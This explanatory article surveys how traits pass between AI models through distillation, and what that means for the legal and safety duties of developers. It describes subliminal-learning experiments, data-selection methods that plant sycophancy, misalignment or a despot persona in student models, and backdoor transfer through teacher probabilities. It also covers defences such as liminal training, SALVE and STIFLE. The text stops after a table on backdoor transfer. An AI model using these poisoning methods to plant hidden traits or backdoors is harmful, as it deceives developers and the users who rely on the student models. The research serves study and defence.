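# Do safety obligations carry over when AI models are trained on other models' outputs?

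## How one model's outputs become another model's training data

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers of language models routinely use it to make a cheap small model from an expensive large one, to merge specialised models into a general one, and sometimes to catch up with a competitor. The student learns from synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model rather than collected from people or measurements. A student can later serve as a teacher, so a model on sale today may be the product of a chain of distillations across several companies and countries.

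People who develop and release AI models have safety obligations under statutes, licences, contracts and, occasionally, court orders. Each obligation usually applies to a particular developer and a particular model, but a chain of models trained on one another's outputs involves several developers and several models. This raises the question of whether the people who train or release a student model have the same obligations as the developer of the teacher model, whose outputs were used to train it. The question is partly legal and partly technical, because the answer depends in part on which of the teacher's properties the student acquires. Both parts depend on how the training works.

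### Next-token probabilities

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from an American AI company, divides training into three stages. Pre-training teaches general language and world knowledge from a large body of text. Mid-training adds knowledge of a domain, such as code or a company's internal documents. Post-training brings out particular behaviour, such as following instructions or holding a conversation, and most of a model's trained refusals come from this stage. The base model is the trained network that a teacher or student starts from, before further training.

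At each position in a training text, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that really came next and shifts the weights to make that token a little more probable. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single known token is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it:

$$\ell = -\log \pi(y_t \mid c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the text so far, $y_t$ is the token that followed, and $\pi$ is the probability the network assigns to that token. The loss is close to zero when this probability is near one and becomes large as it approaches zero.

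### What the student sees

In sequence distillation, the student receives only text. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, collects the answers and trains the student on them with the loss above, exactly as if a person had written them. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probabilities over all possible answers, but there are far too many possible sequences to compute that, as *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out. Developers therefore use a sample of the teacher's answers instead.

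Logit distillation adds the teacher's probabilities for every candidate token at every position (logits are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities). Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at one position as

$$-\sum_a q(a)\log \pi(a) \;=\; H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)=\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

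where $q$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $\pi$ the student's. In words, the cross-entropy equals the teacher's own uncertainty, $H(q)$, plus the gap between the two models, which is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Nothing the student does can change the teacher's uncertainty, so lowering the loss means closing the gap. The developer averages this over all positions in the text.

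A toy vocabulary of three tokens shows the difference. Suppose the text so far is "This bug is a sneaky little", and the two models assign these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Teacher $q$ | Student $\pi$ | Loss if the text contains it, $-\ln \pi$ | Teacher–student score, $\ln(q/\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistake | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.357 | −0.154 |
| typo | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.238 | +0.034 |
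| goblin | 0.10 | 0.01 | 4.605 | +2.303 |

Under sequence distillation, if the teacher writes "mistake", the loss is 0.357 and the update does not reflect the teacher's tendency to mention goblins. About one answer in ten will mention them, and that answer produces a loss of 4.605 and a strong correction. Under logit distillation, the student gets all the teacher's probabilities, $q$, at once. The cross-entropy is 1.046, of which 0.898 is the teacher's uncertainty and 0.148 is the KL divergence. The average loss over many sampled texts is also 1.046, which is why Thinking Machines can say that sampling arrives at the same objective. But sampling takes more text to get there, and for a behaviour that almost never appears, it may take more than anyone collects. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. Knowledge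 of a test passed through plain text, but a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a trigger in the input sets off) passed to a substantial degree only when the student also matched the teacher's probabilities.

Both methods share a weakness. The student trains on text from the teacher or another outside source, but then has to continue from its own text. An early mistake can lead it into a context that no training example covered. Song and Zheng cite a 2011 result on imitation learning, in which a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's own path can, in the worst case, lead to a total error on the order of $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps.

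In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities correct it token by token. Thinking Machines compare ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of your moves. In their example, a small student model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalise the tokens that begin the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because it is entirely predictable from the text before it.

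The usual loss here is the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two models:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$$

For the table above it comes to 0.075. Forward KL, the ordinary version, penalises a student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher rates as likely, while reverse KL penalises it for giving too much to tokens the teacher rates as unlikely. The implementation that needs the least compute scores only the token the student actually wrote, and the table's last column shows these scores. "Goblin" has by far the largest score, but the student writes it once in a hundred tries, so it rarely receives that correction. Even with all three tokens in the calculation, forward KL pushes the student towards "goblin" nearly four times as hard as reverse KL does. The example uses a single invented token, and either loss reaches zero only when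 the models agree completely. Still, it suggests that a developer's choice of loss could affect which of a teacher's rarer habits a student picks up.

Access to the teacher model limits how a student model can be trained on its outputs. Matching the teacher's full probabilities requires its scores for tokens it did not pick and, in the standard form, a vocabulary that both models share. Training on the teacher's text requires neither, nor does having the teacher grade the student's answers. An outsider who can only send prompts and read replies can therefore still collect both answers and grades.

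### Four kinds of chain

Most often, a company trains one of its models on the outputs of another of its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes frontier laboratories as routinely distilling their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Distillation is attractive largely because it can take less computing than reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results). With reinforcement learning, a small model in Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 67.6 per cent on a competition mathematics test after 17,920 hours of processor time. With on-policy distillation, it reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800 hours.

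Laboratories also distil many models into one. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. It then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single student, which wrote its own text and was trained to match the teachers' probabilities over the full vocabulary. This replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning in the company's previous recipe. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists other recent models built in a similar way, including MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2.

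Even when one company controls every link in the chain, a trait can spread before anyone traces its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the real case behind the goblin example in the table. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. Staff traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of the word. The word was also spreading in answers without the personality, and GPT-5.5, which never launched with it, used the word more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which training rewarded a playful style, answers in that style used the word, and staff reused model-written examples as fine-tuning data for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin".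 The post gives no comparison with a model trained without those examples, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from reused text and how much from the original reward.

Companies also train models on the outputs of competitors' models, which they can collect through the paid interfaces those competitors sell. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to improve their own models. It said most of the exchanges were meant to elicit examples of reasoning, coding and tool use, and some had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk testified in court that his company xAI had, to some extent, distilled OpenAI's models. His admission is better evidence than Anthropic's account of its rivals.

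When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can distil the model without an account. Thinking Machines did this with Alibaba's models, fine-tuning the base model Qwen3-8B-Base on answers to 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts-3, a published dataset whose answers came from another Alibaba model, QwQ-32B. The resulting student model scored 60 per cent on a mathematics test. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, raised its score to 70 per cent. Three organisations were involved: Alibaba built the models, the OpenThoughts project collected the answers, and Thinking Machines trained the student. A June 2026 update to Thinking Machines' post about this work applies the method to the newer Qwen3.5 models. A student's base model and teacher can also come from different developers. DeepSeek, for example, trained smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's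 Llama on reasoning text from its own R1 model.

In the last chain, nobody chose a teacher model. Model-written text is all over the web, and developers collect it along with everything else for pre-training. *DeepSeek-V4* reports filtering web data to remove "batched auto-generated and templated content" and so lower the risk of model collapse, in which models trained on their predecessors' outputs lose variety and accuracy. The company kept more than 32 trillion tokens after such filtering. A filter like this would catch pages produced in bulk but would probably miss a well-written chatbot answer that somebody pasted into a forum.

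### Traits, safeguards and duties

People who ask whether safety "carries over" may be asking about harmful traits, protective properties or duties. A harmful trait is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as a bias or a disposition to deceive. A protective property is also a feature of the model, such as a trained habit of refusing to help with weapons. Duties, such as testing a model before release or reporting an accident, fall only on persons, including companies.

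Harmful and protective properties do not necessarily transfer together. A student model can acquire a trait from data that neither mentions nor shows it, an effect known as subliminal learning. But some of a commercial model's safeguards are filters and monitoring that the company runs outside the network, and training on the model's answers cannot transfer those. Trained refusals could transfer through text, but a developer who collects only worked solutions to coding problems will have few refusals in the dataset. Anthropic says that models built by what it calls illicit distillation are unlikely to retain the original safeguards. These differences make the claim plausible, but Anthropic's post includes no measurements of the student models, and the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

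Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs does not by itself transfer a duty, because changing a network's weights cannot bind anyone. The person who trains or releases the student owes a duty connected with the teacher only if a rule creates one, such as a statute covering distilled models, a licence with conditions on outputs, a contract or a court order. For example, Anthropic's terms of service bind the customer who accepts them. Someone who later finds the model's answers to that customer in a public dataset and trains on them has not accepted those terms and, unless another rule applies, owes Anthropic nothing under them, even though any traits the answers carry will still pass to the student. Conversely, if a licence requires anyone who trains on a model's outputs to pass on its restrictions, it binds a developer even when the student shares no measurable trait with the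 teacher.

Each case raises the same questions of what passed between the models, through which channel, and who was responsible for it. In the goblin case, a harmless verbal habit passed through a reward and probably through reused text, and OpenAI dealt with it by retiring the personality, removing the reward and filtering creature words out of its training data. Anthropic's complaint alleges that capability passed without safeguards, through text and grades, and the duties it invokes come from Anthropic's own terms of service and regional access restrictions. When text is collected from the web, it can be impossible to establish who was responsible, because the developer who trained on a page may be unable to find out which model wrote it.

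## A preference passed on through lists of numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an experiment in which filtering a teacher model's text for signs of a trait failed to keep that trait out of a student model. A teacher that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, the researchers trained a copy of the model the teacher was made from on those lists, and the copy began naming owls as its favourite animal. The team published the work in *Nature* in April 2026, and other groups have since repeated it with open-weight models. This research is about traits, and is relevant to duties only indirectly, because it shows that a developer may learn little about a dataset from reading it.

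### The experiment step by step

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba chat model with about seven billion weights. They made a teacher by telling the model, in a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. They then asked this teacher to continue lists of random numbers.

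A filter removed every answer that was not a plain list in the requested format. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, looked for numbers associated with cats, such as 9 (for nine lives) or 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in the ASCII code for letters. The researchers then made the student by training the original Qwen model, without the cat prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. For this sequence distillation they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

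Finally, they asked the student 50 questions about its favourite animal. Across six runs, the student answered "cat" 67.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2.0 per cent for the original model. The runs varied a good deal, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is 49.0 to 86.4 per cent.

In a real chain of models, a teacher's trait would more likely be in its weights than in a prompt. Blank and colleagues also tested this case, training a teacher on 400 questions and answers that expressed a love of cats. After nine passes through the data, its students named cats 19.2 per cent of the time, which was less often than the prompted teacher's students but still far more often than the original model.

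Other kinds of text can also pass on a preference. Blank and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote computer code, even after they removed every sample containing "cat" and had a model screen the rest for subtler references. They also had a teacher that preferred tigers paraphrase an ordinary instruction dataset while keeping its meaning, and a student version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked up the preference. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) added seven more tasks, including lists of colours, names and minerals, reasoning about common-sense questions, and summaries of news stories. Animal preferences passed through all of them, though unevenly. Through news summaries, a preference for whales passed almost completely, while one for giraffes did not pass at all.

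Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, are a more realistic test because developers often train other models on them. Egan and colleagues used worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Their student models rarely showed the preference on the usual questions, but showed it more often when the researchers added a request for step-by-step reasoning, which made the questions more like the training prompts.

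Cloud and colleagues had used the same kind of mathematical reasoning to pass on a teacher model's misalignment. This experiment bears most directly on safety, but most of the follow-up measurements concern preferences for animals. There is therefore much better evidence that a harmless preference can pass through unrelated text than there is about how strongly a harmful disposition does.

### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

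Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the effect. Suppose that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and that a developer gives the teacher its trait by changing those weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. For any input $x$, let $J(x)$ be the table of derivatives showing how much each of the model's outputs changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs on $x$ then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta_T$.

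Now let the student take one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size $\eta$, gradient descent changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\right]\Delta_T$$

The inner product of two changes is positive when they point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point apart. Here it is

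$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\lVert J(x)\Delta_T\rVert^2\right] \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's change. The derivation does not depend on what the inputs are about, so requests for random numbers work as long as the teacher's change affects its answers to them. The same conclusion holds for the cross-entropy loss, with a weighted squared length in place of the plain one, and it holds on average for sampled text.

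A toy model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both starting at zero, shows how this can happen. Suppose its preference for cats equals $w_1$ and its answer to a number question equals $w_1 + 2w_2$. A developer makes a teacher by raising $w_1$ to 0.1, which also moves its number answer from 0 to 0.1. A student with the original weights then trains only on the teacher's number answer. With a step size of 0.1, its first step raises $w_1$ by 0.01 and $w_2$ by 0.02, so its preference for cats increases even though no training example involved cats. By the time its number answer matches the teacher's, its preference is a fifth of the teacher's. If a student from a different base computed its number answer as $-w_1 + 2w_2$, the same training would push $w_1$ down.

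A teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so $\Delta_T$ is zero and the theorem does not apply. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) gives a separate argument for this case. As in logit distillation, the expected loss on such a teacher's data splits into the teacher's uncertainty plus a KL divergence. The system prompt that produced the data brings the divergence to zero, and under mild conditions no other prompt does. In principle, then, lists of numbers identify the cat prompt that produced them, but this does not settle whether a student's training will find it.

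Even for a teacher with changed weights, the theorem covers only a single small step from the shared starting point, while real training takes thousands of steps. After the first step, the student's weights and derivatives are different, so the inner product is no longer a squared length.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied what happens over many training steps in a much smaller network. It had ten outputs for recognising digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, using only the ten digit outputs. They then trained a student, with the same starting weights, to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never trained on a digit, yet it classified 55.28 per cent of test digits correctly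 on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that improved imitation with the direction that improved digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, and on roughly one step in five the similarity was not positive. But when the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed towards digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10.14 per cent, while imitation of the extra outputs continued as well as before. So the guarantee lapses after the first step, but in this network the updates still pointed very slightly towards digit recognition on average, for long enough that the effect added up.

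### What carries the trait

The theorem does not identify which numbers in a list matter, or what changes inside the student. Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the score of one can raise the score of another. This can happen because a language model computes the scores of all the tokens in its vocabulary from a much shorter list of internal values and cannot adjust each score independently. Raising the score of "owl" may also raise that of "087", and training a student on text that often contains "087" may then raise the score of "owl". Schrodi and colleagues tested this idea and found that students still acquired the trait when trained only on tokens without such links. Blank and colleagues add that entanglement would not explain why a student that names cats as its favourite animal never names them as its least favourite.

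Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to what they call divergence tokens, the positions in a text where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Training a student on those positions alone preserves the effect, and leaving them out weakens it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how concentrated the signal is by comparing the probability of each token a teacher wrote under prompts expressing the trait and under neutral prompts. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67 per cent of the total in sequences from an owl-loving teacher, and 71 per cent in sequences from a teacher that tended to give malicious responses.

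However, some of the signal lies outside the most obvious positions. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers excluded from the loss the first token in each example where the teacher and the original model differed. With 10,000 examples, this cut the trait score from 2.00 to 1.10. With 60,000, the drop was proportionally smaller, from 8.50 to 7.10. Later tokens where the two models differed may account for some of the remaining effect, since the researchers masked only the first.

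Divergence tokens locate the signal in the text without explaining what the student learns from it. Blank and colleagues propose that it learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour towards a trait when added to its internal activations. They calculated the teacher's vector as

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

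where $h$ is the original model's activation when it reads a system prompt $s$ followed by a request for numbers $x$. The student's vector is the average shift in activations that its training produced on the same requests. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's.

The researchers then removed the teacher's vector from its activations while it wrote its lists, leaving the cat prompt in place, and the lists passed on almost none of the preference. When they removed the prompt and added the vector instead, the lists did pass on the preference. In the trained student, resetting the activations along its own vector to their original values removed more than half of the preference. Adding that vector to the untrained model produced much of the preference.

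The account also helps to predict which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on Qwen, measuring how strongly each animal's vector could steer the original model and how often students trained on numbers named that animal. The two measures had a correlation of 0.752. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no steering effect (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not pass to students at all. The peacock vector steered the model well, but students acquired the preference for peacocks only after ten passes through the data instead of the usual two.

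Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found evidence against this as a general explanation. Using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they trained some students on numbers from a teacher given a cat prompt and others on numbers from a teacher steered by a cat vector. The students of the steered teacher reproduced the vector at the same layer where the researchers had applied it. The students of the prompted teacher showed no such match, although their preference for cats was at least as strong.

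The choice of vector may explain part of this disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe calculated theirs from requests such as "Tell me about" a given animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the cat prompt and requests for numbers. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to learn a steering vector directly from the prompted teacher's lists, and that failed too. A vector also doesn't explain the digit experiment. Blank and colleagues let a student adjust only the constant offsets in its layers, the nearest equivalent to a steering vector in such a network, and its accuracy stayed close to chance. The interventions on Qwen are strong evidence that a vector accounts for much of the transfer in that model. Whether the same is true for other models and other teachers is unsettled.

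### How much depends on low-rank training

Blank and colleagues found that students picked up the teacher's animal preference only under low-rank training. When they updated all the weights of three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, none of the students preferred the teacher's animal more than the original model had. The effect also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. It appeared with Adam, which rescales the update for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent.

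Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reached a similar conclusion by varying the size of the correction. LoRA replaces each weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can use. With a wolf-loving teacher, Qwen students mentioned wolves in 20.8 per cent of answers at rank 8, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512, against 8.9 per cent for the original model. Under full training the effect disappeared. It also depended on context. The rank-32 students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and when Nief and colleagues left that prompt out of the test, the figure dropped from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent.

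On this evidence, updating all of a student's weights lowers the risk of passing on a hidden trait, but it would be unwise for developers to rely on that. Cloud and colleagues found their strongest and most consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. The digit-recognition student updated all its weights and still acquired the trait. Blank and colleagues also found that styles such as pirate speech could pass, at lower rates, when all the student's weights were updated, if they steered the teacher with a vector instead of prompting it.

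Hu and colleagues found that, under the standard recipe, two Llama 3 models acquired almost none of their teachers' preferences from the numbers. The preferences appeared when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt in both training and testing. They also appeared when the researchers trained only the embedding matrix, the table that converts tokens into vectors, which involves no low-rank correction. A dataset that leaves one student unchanged may therefore still change another student of the same model.

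### Whether teacher and student must share a base model

With number lists, the need for a shared base model is one of the firmest findings. Blank and colleagues trained several students on the lists written by their cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B teacher:

| Student | "Cat" answers before training (%) | "Cat" answers after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7 | 2.9 |
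| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Only the student from the teacher's own pre-training run acquired the preference. Models of different sizes come from separate runs, even within one product family, so students that shared only a product family with the teacher did not acquire it.

Hadley and Gultepe explain this by proposing that the link between a trait and particular numbers is an accident of the weights. In their account, a cat prompt changes the model's choice of numbers in a way unrelated to the meaning of "cat", and only a student with the same accidental connections can link those changes back to cats. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The effect grew 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama, whereas the noise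 should have weakened it if meaningful associations carried the trait. Their explanation also fits Cloud and colleagues' observation that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal.

In some of the chains in use today, teacher and student share a base model. The Thinking Machines student and its on-policy teacher, Qwen3-8B, do, but DeepSeek's R1 and the Llama models trained on its reasoning do not. In most real chains with a common base, teacher and student will also have had different post-training, and there is less evidence about such cases. Blank and colleagues took steering vectors from two variants of OLMo-3-7B, one for chat and one for long reasoning. A vector from either variant helped predict the numbers the other wrote when it had the trait, but less well than the other's own vector did. They did not train a student built from one variant on the other's numbers.

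The condition weakens when the data have more meaning in them. Hu and colleagues cite work by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. A more striking exception comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. In their method the model with the trait writes nothing. It only chooses examples from a preference dataset, in which each prompt $p$ comes with a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected one $r^-$. Given a system prompt $s$ that describes the trait, the method scores each example as

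$$\left[\log \Pr(r^+\mid p,s)-\log \Pr(r^-\mid p,s)\right]-\left[\log \Pr(r^+\mid p)-\log \Pr(r^-\mid p)\right]$$

An example's score is high when the system prompt widens the margin by which the model favours the preferred response. The researchers train a student on only the highest-scoring examples, without the system prompt.

Shetty's (2026) lecture slides on this work, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, describe tests with Tulu 2.5, a standard dataset for training helpful assistants. OLMo2-7B-Instruct scored the examples, and the researchers kept the top tenth and removed any that related directly to the trait being trained. They then trained student models to bring up a chosen animal, to reply in a foreign language after seeing only English examples, and to answer like a despot who wants to subordinate humanity. The effects also appeared in students from other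 model families.

The explanation rests on an approximate regularity in language models. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the notes to Shetty's lecture, write it as

$$\log \Pr(r\mid p,s)\approx\langle\phi(s),\psi(p,r)\rangle$$

where $\phi$ turns a system prompt into a vector and $\psi$ does the same for a prompt and its response. Almost every example then leans slightly towards or away from any given trait, whatever it is about. One example's lean is too small to matter, but thousands of examples that lean the same way can move the student. If different models have roughly the same $\psi$, examples chosen with one model will also move another.

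Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with more worrying traits. They had a small OLMo-2 model select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for misalignment. They then trained five student models, four of them unrelated to the selector, on the selected pairs. The trait increased in all five compared with training on randomly chosen pairs.

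If $\psi$ were fully shared, number lists should also work across models, but they do not. Models may associate ordinary sentences with the same things but differ on arbitrary digits, though neither group tested this directly. In both preference-data studies, the researchers deliberately tried to plant a trait, so the results show what an attacker could do but not how often this happens by accident. The studies also show that a model can influence a student without writing any of the student's training text, which a legal test based on lineage could miss. Anthropic alleges that rivals used Claude in a similar role, to grade answers, although nobody has shown that a trait passed that way.

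### Reducing the transfer

If filtering cannot remove the signal, a developer can try to disrupt it by rewording the data. Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing suppressed the effect, but this depends on which model does the paraphrasing. The tiger preference still passed through paraphrases written by the biased teacher itself. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, reworded the prompts in mathematical reasoning data from biased teachers, and students still acquired the trait in many cases. They also tried freezing the student's early layers, which seem to matter most for the effect. This only partly reduced the trait, and the more layers they froze, the less mathematics the student learned.

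Their own method, liminal training, penalises the student for moving away from the original model early in training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda(t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{student})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and $t$ is progress through training. The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The idea is to hold the student back while it would be picking up the trait, and then leave it free to learn the task.

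Yanagisawa and colleagues tested this on five models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. Ordinary training on number sequences raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for liminal training and 0.03 for training on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The 3.0-point figure looks small beside the 67.7 per cent that Blank and colleagues found because it is an average over several animals, all five models and every stage of training, including many combinations in which little or none of the preference was passed on.

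With reasoning traces, liminal training cut the average gain in the trait from 3.32 points to 0.85, and students kept nearly all of their improvement in mathematics (22.2 points instead of 23.0). Some models did worse. Gemma-3-4B still gained 4.14 points of the trait, down from 13.32, and Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of its improvement in mathematics.

Liminal training hardly helped in the digit experiment. Kitkana and Arora found that it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55.28 to 48.97 per cent. The student learned more slowly at first, then faster as the penalty faded. Language models may behave differently, but a developer who used the method would still need to test the finished student, and would need some idea of which trait to test for.

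### Looking for a trait that nobody has named

Hu and colleagues try to identify the trait from the dataset before anyone trains a student on it. Their method, SALVE, follows from their argument that a prompted teacher's data identify its prompt. SALVE first learns a soft prompt, a set of vectors used in place of words, that makes the data as probable as possible. It then has the model express the soft prompt in words, and builds the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data. In 20 runs across four animals, using number lists from Qwen2.5-7B, 18 of the resulting prompts named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Of the eight other published methods they tried, only one named the animal in any run, and it did so in 7 of 20.

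SALVE also identified the animal in datasets that had barely changed the Llama students trained on them, and it often detected sycophancy or misalignment in the selected preference data. It was much less reliable when the researchers had steered the teacher with a vector, perhaps because a few sentences cannot describe every change to a model's activations. For number lists, SALVE also needs the weights of the model that generated them. A developer who collects text from a competitor's paid service does not have those weights.

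In October 2026 Egan and colleagues published a method that looks for the trait in the students' weights. They describe all earlier defences as requiring knowledge of the trait. This is too strong, since liminal training and paraphrasing do not, but neither of those reveals what the trait is. Their method, STIFLE, uses several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task. A developer trains a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records the change in weights, $\Delta_j$. A trait that colours everything the teacher writes should appear to about the same degree in every $\Delta_j$, while skills such as arithmetic should appear strongly in some and weakly in others. The estimate of the trait's direction is

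$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary from one dataset to another. In effect, the method divides each direction's average by its variance. Suppose that a trait contributes 1 unit on average with a variance of 0.1, and that arithmetic contributes 5 units with a variance of 10. Arithmetic dominates the simple average, but after the division the trait scores 10 and arithmetic 0.5.

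Egan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences and ten tasks. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and checked it on the tenth. Removing the right amount of that direction from the tenth student eliminated the preference with little or no loss of performance on the tasks they could score. Exaggerating the direction made the student mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", so someone who did not know the trait could recognise it.

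The method always returns a direction, whether or not there is a trait to find, so a person still has to interpret the result. It also needs several varied datasets from one teacher. Egan and colleagues tested it only with rank-8 LoRA, and they generated every dataset with the same system prompt. The method's central assumption is that the trait appears consistently across tasks. A backdoor might not, and they leave that case to later work.

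## Teachers with hidden triggers

The preferences in the subliminal-learning experiments can influence almost everything a teacher writes. A backdoor shows only when a prompt contains its trigger, so a teacher with one can still write thousands of normal answers. Whether a student inherits the backdoor depends mostly on whether the student sees the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, and whether the trigger appears in the training prompts.

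### One backdoor, four channels

In October 2026 Mansurov and colleagues compared how a backdoor and knowledge of a test transfer from teacher to student. For the backdoor, they trained teachers based on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Google's Gemma-4B to refuse any request that contained a trigger and to answer other requests normally. The students were either the original model or a smaller one from the same family. They learned from 3,000 lists of numbers or from the teacher's answers to 3,000 ordinary questions, and none saw an example of the backdoor. With each dataset, the researchers trained one student on the text alone and another to match the teacher's probabilities.

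The table gives averages over four students. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions and ARC-Challenge a set of school science questions.

| Training | Refusals when the trigger is present (%) | GPQA score (%) | ARC-Challenge score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 0.8 | 26.3 | 72.7 |
| Number lists, text only | 1.1 | 29.4 | 75.1 |
| Number lists, with probabilities | 5.0 | 28.2 | 74.7 |
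| Ordinary answers, text only | 1.1 | 31.1 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary answers, with probabilities | 57.5 | 31.1 | 75.2 |

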